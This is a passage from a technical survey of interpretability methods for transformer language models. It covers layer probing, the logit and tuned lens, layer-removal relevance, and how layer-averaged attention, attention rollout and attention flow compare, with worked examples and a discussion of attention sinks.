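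Some of this signal comes from the name appearing in the prompt. Word counts alone reached an F1 of 0.65 to 0.68. When Brink and colleagues inserted the correct answer into an unrelated passage, the linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and that of a probe with a small neural network on top fell almost to chance.

Learned weights are also a poor guide to how much information each layer holds. Because of the residual connection, neighbouring layers hold much of the same information, so moving weight between them may hardly change the result. The weights also depend on the scale of each layer's vectors. If one layer's vectors were twice as long, half the weight would have the same effect.

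Ulanovski and colleagues found that a learned weighted sum of the layers did worse in classification tests than the best single layer in all 20 combinations, and worse than the last layer in 11. Such a sum could match any single layer by giving it all the weight, so the problem was probably in the training. When they combined the layers with a graph neural network, which lets the layers' vectors interact before the prediction, all layers of Gemma2-2B contributed about equally. If one study finds a narrow band of useful layers and another finds an even spread, the difference may therefore be due as much to how the layers were combined as to the model.

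### Answer correctness and the best relative depth

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) looked for a layer that shows whether an answer is right. They gave five models (1 to 8 billion parameters) each question with each candidate answer and saved the hidden state at the last token. From 50 questions, they computed the average difference between the states for correct and incorrect answers, then scored new answers by how far their states pointed in that direction. They report that the best layer was about 65–70% of the way up the stack, or 56–70% counting by actual layer.

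In the first version of the paper, this method beat the models' own probabilities by 10 to 32 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. But Armstrong and colleagues titled the revised version *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

Some results in the first version already suggested this. When the method chose among five answers that the models had written to each TriviaQA question, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, although a perfect choice would have given 46.7%. The comparison with the models' probabilities on the other benchmarks was also uneven, because only the method used labelled questions (50 of them). On TruthfulQA, the direction may partly reflect how true answers are phrased.

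The depth estimate is also less certain than it sounds. Armstrong and colleagues tested no setting below 60%, so they couldn't have found a peak in the lower half. For Llama-3.2-1B, they chose layer 9 of 16 using a small validation set, but in their full comparison layer 12 scored 53.2% on the test questions, against 44.2% for layer 9. The paper also lists Qwen-2.5-7B with 32 layers, but it has 28.

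*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) provides better evidence for a similar range. It trained truth probes on every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with 100,000 labels. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the model's depth. Using it instead of the last layer cut the error rate by 8.4 points in the smallest model, but by only 1.8 points in the largest.

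| What the study reads | Models | Best relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Text representations for 32 tasks (Skean and colleagues) | Pythia, Llama 3, BERT, Mamba and others | Often near 50% |
| Memory or prompt, last token of the name (Brink and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 44%, 44%, 64% |
| Memory or prompt, first generated token (Brink and colleagues) | The same three | 50%, 59%, 75% |
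| Answer correctness (Armstrong and colleagues) | Five models, 1–8 billion parameters | 56–70% |
| Truth (*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*) | Seven Qwen2.5 models | 64–80% |

The best layers to read depend on the token position, even when the question stays the same. The learned weights peaked two to five layers later at the first generated token than at the last token of the name. Brink and colleagues suggest that the name's own states mostly carry information about the name itself, while the first generated token reflects more abstract processing. The best layers also depend on the task, because judging an answer requires the model to have combined the question with the answer, whereas sorting texts by topic may not. Brink and colleagues' weights also peaked deeper in Qwen than in Llama at both positions.

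### Decoding hidden states into words

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels. It takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the last one, applying the model's final normalisation and its output matrix $W_U$:

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

At the last position of "The film was not", this gives the next word the model would predict if it stopped at layer $l$. The words usually look unrelated in early layers and get closer to the model's final prediction in later ones. *PatchLens* (2026) points out two limits: later layers may overwrite the top word, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top word. For example, a state could encode that the sentence is a film review without making "review" a likely next word.

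The lens itself can also produce a meaningless result, because middle layers don't encode information in the form that the output matrix is trained to decode. The tuned lens (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this by learning a linear map for each layer before decoding. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the tuned lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36 and made the computation behind one completion visible six layers earlier.

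The two lenses can give opposite results for the same layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the top early-layer predictions were mostly rare words with the logit lens and mostly common words with the tuned lens. The paper describes the logit lens as unreliable there. But the tuned lens is a trained map, which would also produce common words if the early states held little usable information, so its results alone don't show that the model starts from common words.

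Stopping a model early can show what the last layers add. Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, trained GPT-2 Small to continue number sequences that wrap around at 13, then tested it on these and on sequences that wrap around at other numbers. When stopped after layer 10 of 12, the model got 53.4% right on sequences that wrap at 13 and 56.9% on the others. After layer 12, it got 93.2% and 50.0%. The last two layers greatly improved accuracy on the training task and slightly reduced it on the other sequences, which fits the view that last layers specialise.

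Chang and colleagues also estimated how much information each layer's state holds about the answer. The estimate peaked at 0.272 in layer 10 and fell to 0.019 in layer 12. The layer 12 estimate is probably too low, because overall accuracy was highest at that layer, and a state can't produce right answers if it holds almost no information about them. The estimate probably reflects the geometry of the states as well as their content.

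### Information that the model ignores

A probe can detect information that no later layer uses. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by removing it and seeing whether the output changes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* summarises a method by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who train a linear probe, delete the direction it relies on from the hidden state, and repeat the process. If a probe reads only the first number of the state (3, 1), deletion leaves (0, 1). If the model then behaves as before, it probably didn't need the information, at least in that linear form.

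*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) shows that what can be read from a layer can differ greatly from what the model uses. Probes scored at least 0.999 at every layer of two models that process both images and text, so the scores couldn't show which layers mattered. In Chameleon-7B, changing the state along a single direction had the intended effect. In the part of BAGEL that interprets images, changing it along one direction or a larger set of directions had no selective effect. The paper suggests that the information there is entangled with the model's general abilities.

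*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap among the features a single probe uses. It split hidden states into many features and compared the ones a probe relied on with the ones that drove the model's output. Removing the features common to both groups flipped the output much more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features. Many of the features behind a probe's success therefore reflect what the model is doing but don't cause it.

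### Removing a layer

The residual connection makes it easy to remove a whole layer, since the hidden state can skip it. Testing every layer this way means running the model on a benchmark once per layer, so many researchers instead use the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, which takes less compute. If the layer hardly changes the direction of the hidden state, they count it as unimportant.

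Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that cosine similarity can fail completely as a measure of a layer's importance. For any dataset without repeated inputs, one can construct a transformer that answers every input correctly but gets every one wrong if the layer that changes its states least is removed. This is possible because later layers can amplify a small change. Suppose a layer turns (100, 0) into (100, 1). The cosine similarity between the two is 0.99995, so the layer appears to do almost nothing, but if a later layer bases the answer only on the second number, the answer depends entirely on that change.

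Real models show a milder version of this. Hinostroza and colleagues define a layer's relevance as the share of above-chance accuracy that disappears with it:

$$\text{relevance}(l) = 1 - \frac{\max(\text{accuracy without } l - \text{chance},\, 0)}{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

If a model scores 80% on four-choice questions and 36% without a given layer, subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 55 and 11 points, so the layer's relevance is $1 - 11/55 = 0.8$. In OLMo, layer 16 looked unimportant by cosine similarity, but removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. Over the middle 28 layers, the correlation between how much a layer changed the representations and how much removing it hurt accuracy was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo.

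Cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. A random order of 28 layers would be wrong about 96% of the time, so cosine similarity was barely better than chance at finding the exact rank. By the paper's stricter definition of a serious error, it failed in 53.6% of cases.

A layer's relevance also depends on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered performance by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and 1% on a programming one. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved performance on mathematics by about 25%. A layer's importance also changed when Hinostroza and colleagues removed other layers, so a layer may look dispensable only because another can compensate for it. Removing a layer also means that the next one receives states that did not occur in training. In Llama-3-8B, a short round of further training largely erased the differences between methods of choosing which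 quarter of the layers to remove.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, combined probing with removal. They wrote the same pattern in two vocabularies, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", and trained probes on what each layer adds to the hidden state. Probes trained on one vocabulary were best at recognising the pattern in the other vocabulary in the middle layers, where the visible word was harder to identify. This is consistent with the finding that words stay identifiable at high layers, because the residual connection can carry a word forward even if a layer adds nothing about it.

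To test which layers the model uses, Zhang and colleagues subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer and measured how much the later layer's own contribution changed. Subtracting contributions from middle layers tended to cause the largest changes. This agrees with what can be read from the layers, but the test measures changes inside the model, which can be large without changing the answer.

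### Why a rich layer can have uninformative attention

An attention map describes what a layer moves between positions, but a hidden state also holds what earlier layers added. Suppose layer 8 copies the meaning of "not" to the last position of "The film was not dull". A probe at that position can find the negation in both layer 9 and layer 20, even if no head after layer 8 gives "not" any weight. In those later layers, the last position may attend mostly to itself while the feed-forward blocks do the remaining computation.

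Chang and colleagues measured attention to the tokens that a task depends on, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice question. They excluded attention to the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention to the relevant tokens peaked at 0.16 in layer 21 and fell to 0.009 in the last layer, where attention to the last token was 0.51. Yet the model computes its answer from the last layer's state. In GPT-2 Small, attention to the relevant numbers peaked in layer 8, while overall accuracy kept rising until layer 12.

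Chang and colleagues treat the peaks in attention and information as coinciding. They roughly do, since both fall in the middle-to-late layers, but the paper reports these attention figures for only four models, each on one dataset. A layer that is good for probing may come after the one that gathered the evidence, so a high probe score alone doesn't justify giving that layer's attention map more weight in an explanation.

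## Averaging attention over layers compared with multiplying it through them

If probes can't show which layers' attention matters for a decision, the simplest choice is to average attention over the layers, counting each one equally. Attention rollout instead multiplies the layers' attention maps together to follow information from the input tokens up to the position that makes the prediction. The two methods use the same attention weights but can rank tokens in opposite orders, because the layer average is only one of the terms in the expanded rollout formula.

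### Computing the layer average

Take a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads. Let $A^{(l,h)}$ be the attention map of head $h$ in layer $l$, and let $r$ be the position whose final hidden state produces the prediction, which is [CLS] in BERT and the last token in a decoder. The layer average gives token $j$ the score

$$s_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} A^{(l)}_{rj}, \qquad A^{(l)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(l,h)}$$

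The procedure is short:

1. Run the model once on the input and save its attention weights.
2. Average the heads' maps within each layer.
3. Average the resulting maps over the layers.
4. Read off row $r$.

The scores sum to 1 because every row of every map does. If all layers have the same number of heads, the result is the plain mean of all $L \times H$ maps, so averaging over heads first or layers first gives the same result.

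The layer average computes its scores from only row $r$ of each map. For the 1,000-token input to Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 1 million of the 500 million weights. The rest describe how the other positions attended to one another.

*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) describes a Python library that applies attribution methods to text-generating models. These methods include attention weights, gradient-based methods and methods that remove parts of the input. The paper calls aggregation "a fundamental but often overlooked step", and users can easily overlook it in Inseq because the library aggregates by default. Its attention method returns one weight per layer and head for each pair of tokens. Inseq then averages these weights over heads and layers unless the user chooses something else.

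Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe averaging over layers and heads as a typical approach for transformers. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (*Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, 2025) reviewed research published between January 2020 and January 2024, mostly on models that combine several types of input, and found that attention-based techniques were the most common kind of explanation. They counted every way of using attention, so their review doesn't show how many studies averaged it. They also note that few researchers had examined residual connections, which the layer average omits.

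### Reasons for counting every layer

One reason to use all the layers is that the relevant heads may lie at any depth. In the field-goal example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a user who picked one layer in advance could easily have missed the useful head in layer 19. This is only one example, and it also shows the weakness of weighting all heads equally. In a model with 1,024 heads, a head that gives one token a weight of 0.9 adds only 0.0009 to that token's average score. Attention spread evenly over 1,000 tokens would give each token 0.001, so one decisive head only about doubles a token's score, and a few dozen heads that all attend to an irrelevant token can easily outweigh it.

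The structure of the model provides a second argument. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so row $r$ of every layer's map affects the final state directly. Chlenski and colleagues point out that the log-odds between two answers are linear in the normalised final state. This means one can split a prediction into a contribution from each attention and feed-forward block. Apart from a normalisation factor, the attention blocks contribute

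$$\sum_{l,h}\sum_j A^{(l,h)}_{rj}\, u^{(l,h)}_j$$

where $u^{(l,h)}_j$ measures how far the vector that head $h$ takes from position $j$ pushes the log-odds towards one answer. Every layer appears in this sum, which is a good reason not to leave any out.

However, this sum reduces to the layer average only if all the $u$ values are the same constant. Since each row of weights sums to 1, attention would then add the same amount to the log-odds whatever the text was, and no token would matter more than another, which defeats the purpose of the average. The weights can at most show how much a head takes from each position, but the effect on the answer depends on what the head takes.

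A third argument for averaging is that it may cancel noise. If each layer's map were the true importance of the tokens plus an independent error, averaging 32 layers would shrink the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because neighbouring layers work on similar hidden states. Averaging also can't remove an error that all layers share, such as high weight on the first token or on a separator.

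The best-supported argument for averaging over layers is that it takes little computation. The model computes attention weights anyway, so the average needs only one forward pass. Some fast implementations of attention never store the full maps, so the weights have to be recomputed from the hidden states. Cohen-Wang and colleagues timed a method on Llama-3.1-8B that combines the same weights with learned coefficients instead of equal ones. Even with recomputation, it took less than half as long as a forward pass and less than an eighth as long as a backward pass, which gradients require. Ablation needed at least 32 forward passes per example to give attributions as good as those of the learned method. The layer average is similarly fast, but its speed is not evidence of its accuracy, and rollout also needs only one forward pass.

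### Attention rollout

Averaging attention over layers doesn't account for how lower layers mix tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed rollout to correct for this. It represents the model as a graph with one node for each position at each layer, and edges from each node to the positions it draws on in the layer below. Rollout traces every route through the graph from a position in the top layer to each input token.

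It starts, like the layer average, with the mean of the heads in each layer. The next step adds the residual connection. If $V_l$ holds the hidden states after layer $l$, and one ignores the value matrices and feed-forward blocks, then

$$V_{l+1} = V_l + A^{(l+1)} V_l = \big(A^{(l+1)} + I\big)V_l$$

The identity matrix $I$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it stands for each position keeping its own state. The rows of $A + I$ sum to 2. Dividing by 2 makes them sum to 1 again, which gives the half-and-half mix:

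$$\hat A^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I$$

The last step multiplies the mixed maps together, with the top layer on the left, and reads off row $r$ of the result:

$$R = \hat A^{(L)}\,\hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

Rollout traces tokens through the layers by matrix multiplication. The weight of one route is the product of the weights along it. If the top position takes 0.4 of its state from position 2, and position 2 took 0.45 of its state from token 1, that route brings $0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.18$ of token 1 to the top. A token's rollout score is the sum of these weights over all routes from that token to the top position. With five tokens and 12 layers, there are $5^{11}$, or about 49 million, routes between the top position and any one input token. The matrix product sums their weights without listing the routes.

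The equal split is an assumption, and Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements of BERT showed that it overstates mixing. Averaging the heads also loses information about routes through particular heads, because it treats every head in one layer as equally connected to every head in the next. To study a single head $k$ in layer $l$, Abnar and Zuidema suggest multiplying its attention map by the rollout of the layers below, which still averages the heads in those layers.

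Abnar and Zuidema state that the computation for rollout grows with $L \cdot n^2$ for $L$ layers and $n$ tokens. Multiplying row $r$ of the top map by one lower map at a time achieves this. With 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, that takes about 32 million multiplications, which is little compared with running the model. But unlike the layer average, rollout needs every row of the lower maps.

Neither method's scores depend on which answer one wants to explain. The attention method in Inseq doesn't use the predicted token. PyHealth, a software library for clinical prediction, includes a version of rollout that accepts a target class but ignores it. If a model gives a patient a 60% chance of one diagnosis and a 40% chance of another, the patient's medical codes get the same scores for both diagnoses.

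### Three tokens and two layers

Suppose a decoder receives "Not dull." as three tokens and makes its prediction from the full stop. Its head-averaged maps are

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 1, "dull" gives 0.9 of its attention to "Not". In layer 2, the full stop gives 0.8 of its attention to "dull".

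The layer average uses only the bottom rows. It is $(0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.10$ for "Not" and $(0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45$ for "dull", so "dull" looks four and a half times as important as "Not".

If information could move only through attention, with no residual connection, one would multiply the two maps directly. The bottom row of $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ gives "Not" a score of

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.83$$

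and "dull" only 0.09. The middle term, 0.72, is the route from "Not" through the position of "dull" to the full stop.

For rollout, the bottom row of $\hat A^{(2)}$ is (0.05, 0.4, 0.55), and the three rows of $\hat A^{(1)}$ are (1, 0, 0), (0.45, 0.55, 0) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). Multiplying gives

$$0.05\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.4\,(0.45, 0.55, 0) + 0.55\,(0.05, 0.05, 0.9) = (0.2575,\ 0.2475,\ 0.495)$$

| Method | "Not" | "dull" | "." |
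|---|---|---|---|
| Layer average | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Product of the two maps | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Rollout, half-and-half mix | 0.2575 | 0.2475 | 0.495 |
| Rollout, one fifth attention | 0.065 | 0.148 | 0.787 |

Rollout scores "Not" slightly higher than "dull", the reverse of the layer average's ranking. Most of the score for "Not" (0.18 of 0.2575) comes through the position of "dull", after layer 1 has moved the negation there. This route depends on the attention from "dull" to "Not", which is in the second row of the layer 1 map. The layer average uses only the third row, the full stop's attention, so it can't include this route. It counts the full stop's attention to the position of "dull" as attention to the word "dull" alone.

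The reversal also depends on the mixing weight $\lambda$, the share of each new state that comes from attention, because it controls how much information travels along the indirect route. Rollout ranks "Not" first only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.49. With $\lambda = 0.2$, which is closer to what Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT, the state at "dull" still comes mostly from "dull" itself after layer 1. Rollout then gives "dull" more than twice the score of "Not", which puts the two words in the same order as the layer average.

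### The layer average as one term of rollout

Leaving out the division by 2, rollout for two layers is

$$\big(A^{(2)} + I\big)\big(A^{(1)} + I\big) = I + \big(A^{(1)} + A^{(2)}\big) + A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$$

Each part describes a set of routes. $I$ is the route that uses the residual connection in both layers, so nothing moves. $A^{(1)} + A^{(2)}$ covers routes that pass through attention once, in either layer, and $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ covers routes that pass through it twice. (A step through attention can end at the position where it began, since positions also attend to themselves.)

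Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, do the same for any number of layers:

$$\big(A^{(L)} + I\big)\cdots\big(A^{(1)} + I\big) = I + \sum_{l} A^{(l)} + \sum_{i<j} A^{(j)}A^{(i)} + \dots + A^{(L)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

We can group the routes in rollout by number of attention steps and divide each group by the number of layer combinations it contains. There are $L$ ways to take one step, so the one-step group becomes $\frac{1}{L}\sum_l A^{(l)}$, which is the layer average. The layer average is therefore rollout restricted to direct routes, where a token's information moves once and otherwise stays where it is.

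In the three-token example, the half-and-half mix weights the groups by 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4:

$$\tfrac14(0, 0, 1) + \tfrac12(0.10, 0.45, 0.45) + \tfrac14(0.83, 0.09, 0.08) = (0.2575,\ 0.2475,\ 0.495)$$

With only two layers, the layer average supplies half of rollout. In a deep model, it can supply almost none. A model with 32 layers has 32 ways to take one step, 496 ways to take two and about 601 million ways to take 16, out of $2^{32}$, or 4.3 billion, in total. If $\lambda$ is the same in every layer, the share of the total weight on routes with $k$ steps is

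$$\binom{L}{k}\lambda^k(1-\lambda)^{L-k}$$

so direct routes carry $L\lambda(1-\lambda)^{L-1}$. For 32 layers, this gives:

| $\lambda$ | No steps | One step (layer average) | Two or more steps | Mean number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.249 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.844 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.0008 | 0.006 | 0.993 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | $7 \times 10^{-9}$ | almost 1 | 16 |

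The share of one-step routes is highest when $\lambda = 1/L$, where routes take one step on average. In a 32-layer model, the maximum is 0.374, so no single $\lambda$ makes one-step routes the majority. With half-and-half mixing, the layer average is a negligible part of rollout. In BERT-base, which has 12 layers, a $\lambda$ of 0.19 would give one-step routes about 0.22 of the total. That $\lambda$ is close to the mixing ratio Kobayashi and colleagues measured, although their ratio counts only what comes from other positions.

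The two methods could still agree despite a small share, since the longer products could resemble the layer average. In the extreme case where every row of every map contains the same weights, all the products are identical to the single maps, so rollout and the layer average would rank the tokens in the same order, apart from token $r$ itself. Neither would then show anything specific to the prediction. But Chlenski and colleagues found that the two methods' results are almost unrelated in current models.

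### Whether the indirect routes help

Rollout includes more routes than averaging does, but Liang and colleagues argue that many of them make the explanation worse. They found that rollout produced nearly the same map for different texts, with most of the weight on a few unimportant tokens. They explain that this happens because a model gathers context in fewer steps than it has layers, so the long products mostly multiply weights that the model placed on a token because it had nothing useful to gather.

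To measure how much grammar the maps contain, a separate network was trained to predict, from a map alone, which word each word in a sentence depends on. In "The film was not dull", for example, "The" depends on "film". The table shows the percentage of words for which the network predicted this correctly.

| Map | BERT-base | Qwen2-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (layer average) | 81.3 | 63.6 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
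| Two steps | 72.9 | 60.6 | 57.3 | 58.9 |
| Three steps | 66.4 | 55.2 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| Rollout | 46.2 | 50.5 | 44.2 | 53.8 |

The layer average did best in all four models, and rollout did much worse. This makes sense if heads often link a word directly to the word it depends on, because multiplying maps would blur those links.

Results were less uniform in a second experiment, in which Liang and colleagues treated the maps as images and trained a classifier to recognise which text had produced each one. They tested it on maps from a model it had not seen. For ELECTRA-base, it recognised 95.2% of one-step maps, 58.1% of three-step maps and 13.6% of rollout maps. For Qwen2-1.5B, it recognised more three-step maps (76.5%) than one-step maps (52.6%), and again the fewest rollout maps (27.9%). Some indirect routes therefore carry a recognisable pattern that several models share. Rollout probably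 loses it because the half-and-half mix puts most of the weight on much longer routes.

These results show what another network can extract from a whole map. An explanation uses only one row to find the tokens that influenced a decision. A map could contain the full grammar of a sentence and still give a high score to a word that had no effect on the answer.

### Attention flow

Rollout scores shrink as routes get longer. A route through six edges with a weight of 0.5 each has a weight of only 0.016. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight in the mixed maps as a capacity, like the width of a pipe. A single route can carry as much as its narrowest edge allows, so the same six edges would carry 0.5.

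A token's score is the maximum flow between the top position and that token, the largest amount that can travel between them. No edge may carry more than its capacity, and inflow must equal outflow at every node in between. Because several routes may share an edge, adding up the narrowest edge of each route can overstate the maximum. An algorithm therefore has to find the best way to divide the capacity, separately for each input token.

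The three-token example can be solved by hand because no two routes to the same token share an edge. "Not" can receive 0.05 directly, 0.40 through the position of "dull" and 0.05 through the position of the full stop, for a total of 0.50. "Dull" receives $0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45$ and the full stop 0.55. The order is the same as for rollout with the half-and-half mix, but the scores are closer together. They also don't sum to 1, because each token's flow is calculated separately, with the whole network available.

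Abnar and Zuidema saw the same contrast in real sentences, where flow spread its scores over a set of important tokens and rollout was more focused. In their view, rollout measures how much of each token reaches the top if the weights are exact proportions, while flow measures the most that could reach it. They argue that rollout's strictness isn't an advantage, since the weights are only rough proportions.

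Flow needs much more computation, which grows with $L^2 \cdot n^4$. With 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, that comes to $10^{15}$, about 30 million times the figure for rollout. These are rates of growth, not running times, but they show why flow is impractical for long prompts.

Computing a single flow from the output to all the input tokens, and using the amount that reaches each token as its score, takes less computation than finding a separate maximum flow for each token. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, point out that the solution is often not unique. In the example, 0.40 arrives at the position of "dull" and can continue to either "Not" or "dull". "Not" can therefore receive anything from 0.05 to 0.50, and "dull" anything from 0 to 0.45, without changing the total flow of 1, so two correct algorithms could rank the words in opposite orders. They solve this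 by adding a penalty for flows that come close to an edge's limits, which leaves only one best solution. Computing a separate maximum for each token also avoids the problem, because the size of a maximum flow is always unique even if the routes are not.

There is also a theoretical argument for flow. Shapley values divide credit among the players in a cooperative game by giving each player the average amount they add when players join one by one, taken over all possible orders. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, prove that attention flows are Shapley values, at least within a layer, and that attention weights and leave-one-out scores are not, except in a degenerate case. They therefore recommend using flow alongside more traditional explanations. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht object that the proof does not account for flows that are not unique.

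A more basic limitation is that the meaning of a Shapley value depends on the game used to define it. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) extends the result to models with both an encoder and a decoder, and defines the value of a group of tokens as the sum of their separate maximum flows. A token therefore always adds its own flow, regardless of which tokens came before it, so its flow is its Shapley value by definition. Any other fixed list of scores would also be Shapley values if a group's value were defined as the sum of its tokens' scores. The game also measures flow through the attention graph, not the model's output, so the result doesn't show that removing a high-scoring token would change the prediction.

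### Tests on verb number and sentiment

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on a task where it is fairly clear which word should matter. A model reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. They trained a small encoder with 6 layers and 8 attention heads per layer. It made its prediction from the final state of [CLS] and was correct in 96% of cases.

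For each of 2,000 test sentences, they replaced one token at a time with a placeholder for unknown words and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They computed Spearman's rank correlation between these changes and the [CLS] scores at each layer. For rollout and flow, the score at a given layer covers all layers up to and including that one.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
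|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of that layer alone | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, rollout reached 0.71 and flow 0.70, far above the 0.29 for plain attention. But plain attention in the first layer, which is much simpler than either method, reached 0.69. The difference of 0.02 between it and rollout is small compared with the spread between sentences, which was about 0.25.

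The correlation was high in the first layer and near or below zero in the middle layers, which fits the view that only first-layer weights apply directly to words. These results also support the argument that one can't know in advance which layer to use, since the last layer did much worse than the first despite being closest to the prediction.

In layer 1, rollout differs from plain attention only in adding the identity matrix, yet it did worse, at 0.32 against 0.69. Adding the matrix raises the score of [CLS] and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged, so the whole drop must come from the change in [CLS]'s rank. A comparison that left out [CLS] might have favoured rollout more in the lower layers. By layer 6, the path that stays at [CLS] in every layer has a weight of only $0.5^6$, or 1.6%, so it matters much less.

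Input gradients gave similar results. At the last layer, the correlations were 0.46 for plain attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. First-layer attention reached 0.53, so rollout again had almost no advantage over it, while flow had a modest one.

The results were much weaker on an ordinary task. Abnar and Zuidema fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On 100 examples, the correlations with input gradients at the last layer were 0.09 for plain attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. All three are close to zero, and the differences between them are small for a sample of this size. Abnar and Zuidema report no ablation results for this model. Gradients are an imperfect reference, so they could be partly responsible for the low correlations.

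Abnar and Zuidema also looked at how BERT resolves pronouns. In "The author talked to Sara about [MASK] book", rollout and flow matched the model's preference between "his" and "her", but attention in the last layer did not. In "Mary convinced John of [MASK] love", only flow matched it. These two examples illustrate the methods but are too few to rank them. All these models are encoders. They warn that in a decoder, where tokens can't attend to later positions, both methods would favour early tokens unless one corrects for how many positions can attend to each token.

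Abnar and Zuidema did not test the layer average. They compared rollout and flow with one layer's attention at a time, so their results show that combining layers works better than using the last layer alone, but not that multiplying attention maps works better than averaging them. In the examples they plotted, attention was almost uniform above layer 3, and adding nearly uniform rows to the first layer's row would hardly change the order of the tokens. On verb number, the average could therefore have come close to the first layer's 0.69, even though it does not follow indirect routes through the layers.

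## Attention sinks, position bias and collapse with depth

Attention in the middle and upper layers of most large language models is far from uniform, unlike in Abnar and Zuidema's small encoder. A large share goes to an attention sink, a token that has little bearing on the answer and is usually the first in the input. Sinks distort the layer average directly. They also speed up a separate problem with rollout, which is that it concentrates on the first token as layers are added, even when no head gives that token extra attention.

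### Why heads attend to the first token

Softmax uses only the differences between scores. If a head detects negation, three words with equal scores each get a third of the weight, whether they all score 5 or all score −5. The head must therefore distribute its full weight even when no word is relevant, and spreading it evenly would add an average of unrelated words to the hidden state.

A token with a short value vector solves this problem. Suppose the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and all the others have length 5. If the head gives 0.95 of its weight to the first token, its output has length at most $0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 5 = 0.345$, so the head does almost nothing. This fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that BERT's heads often give their largest weights to tokens with short transformed vectors. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026),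 a survey of more than 200 studies, discusses this kind of explanation as "no-op theory", after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

A sink's value vector needn't be exactly zero. In a decoder, the first position attends only to itself, so if every prompt begins with the same start token, that token's hidden state at a given layer is the same for every prompt. A head that attends to it adds the same vector each time, which carries no information about the text. The first position is also the only one that all the others can attend to, so it is always available as a sink.

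According to Su and colleagues, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. In BERT, the usual sink changes from [CLS] in early layers to [SEP] in middle layers and punctuation, such as full stops, in deep layers.

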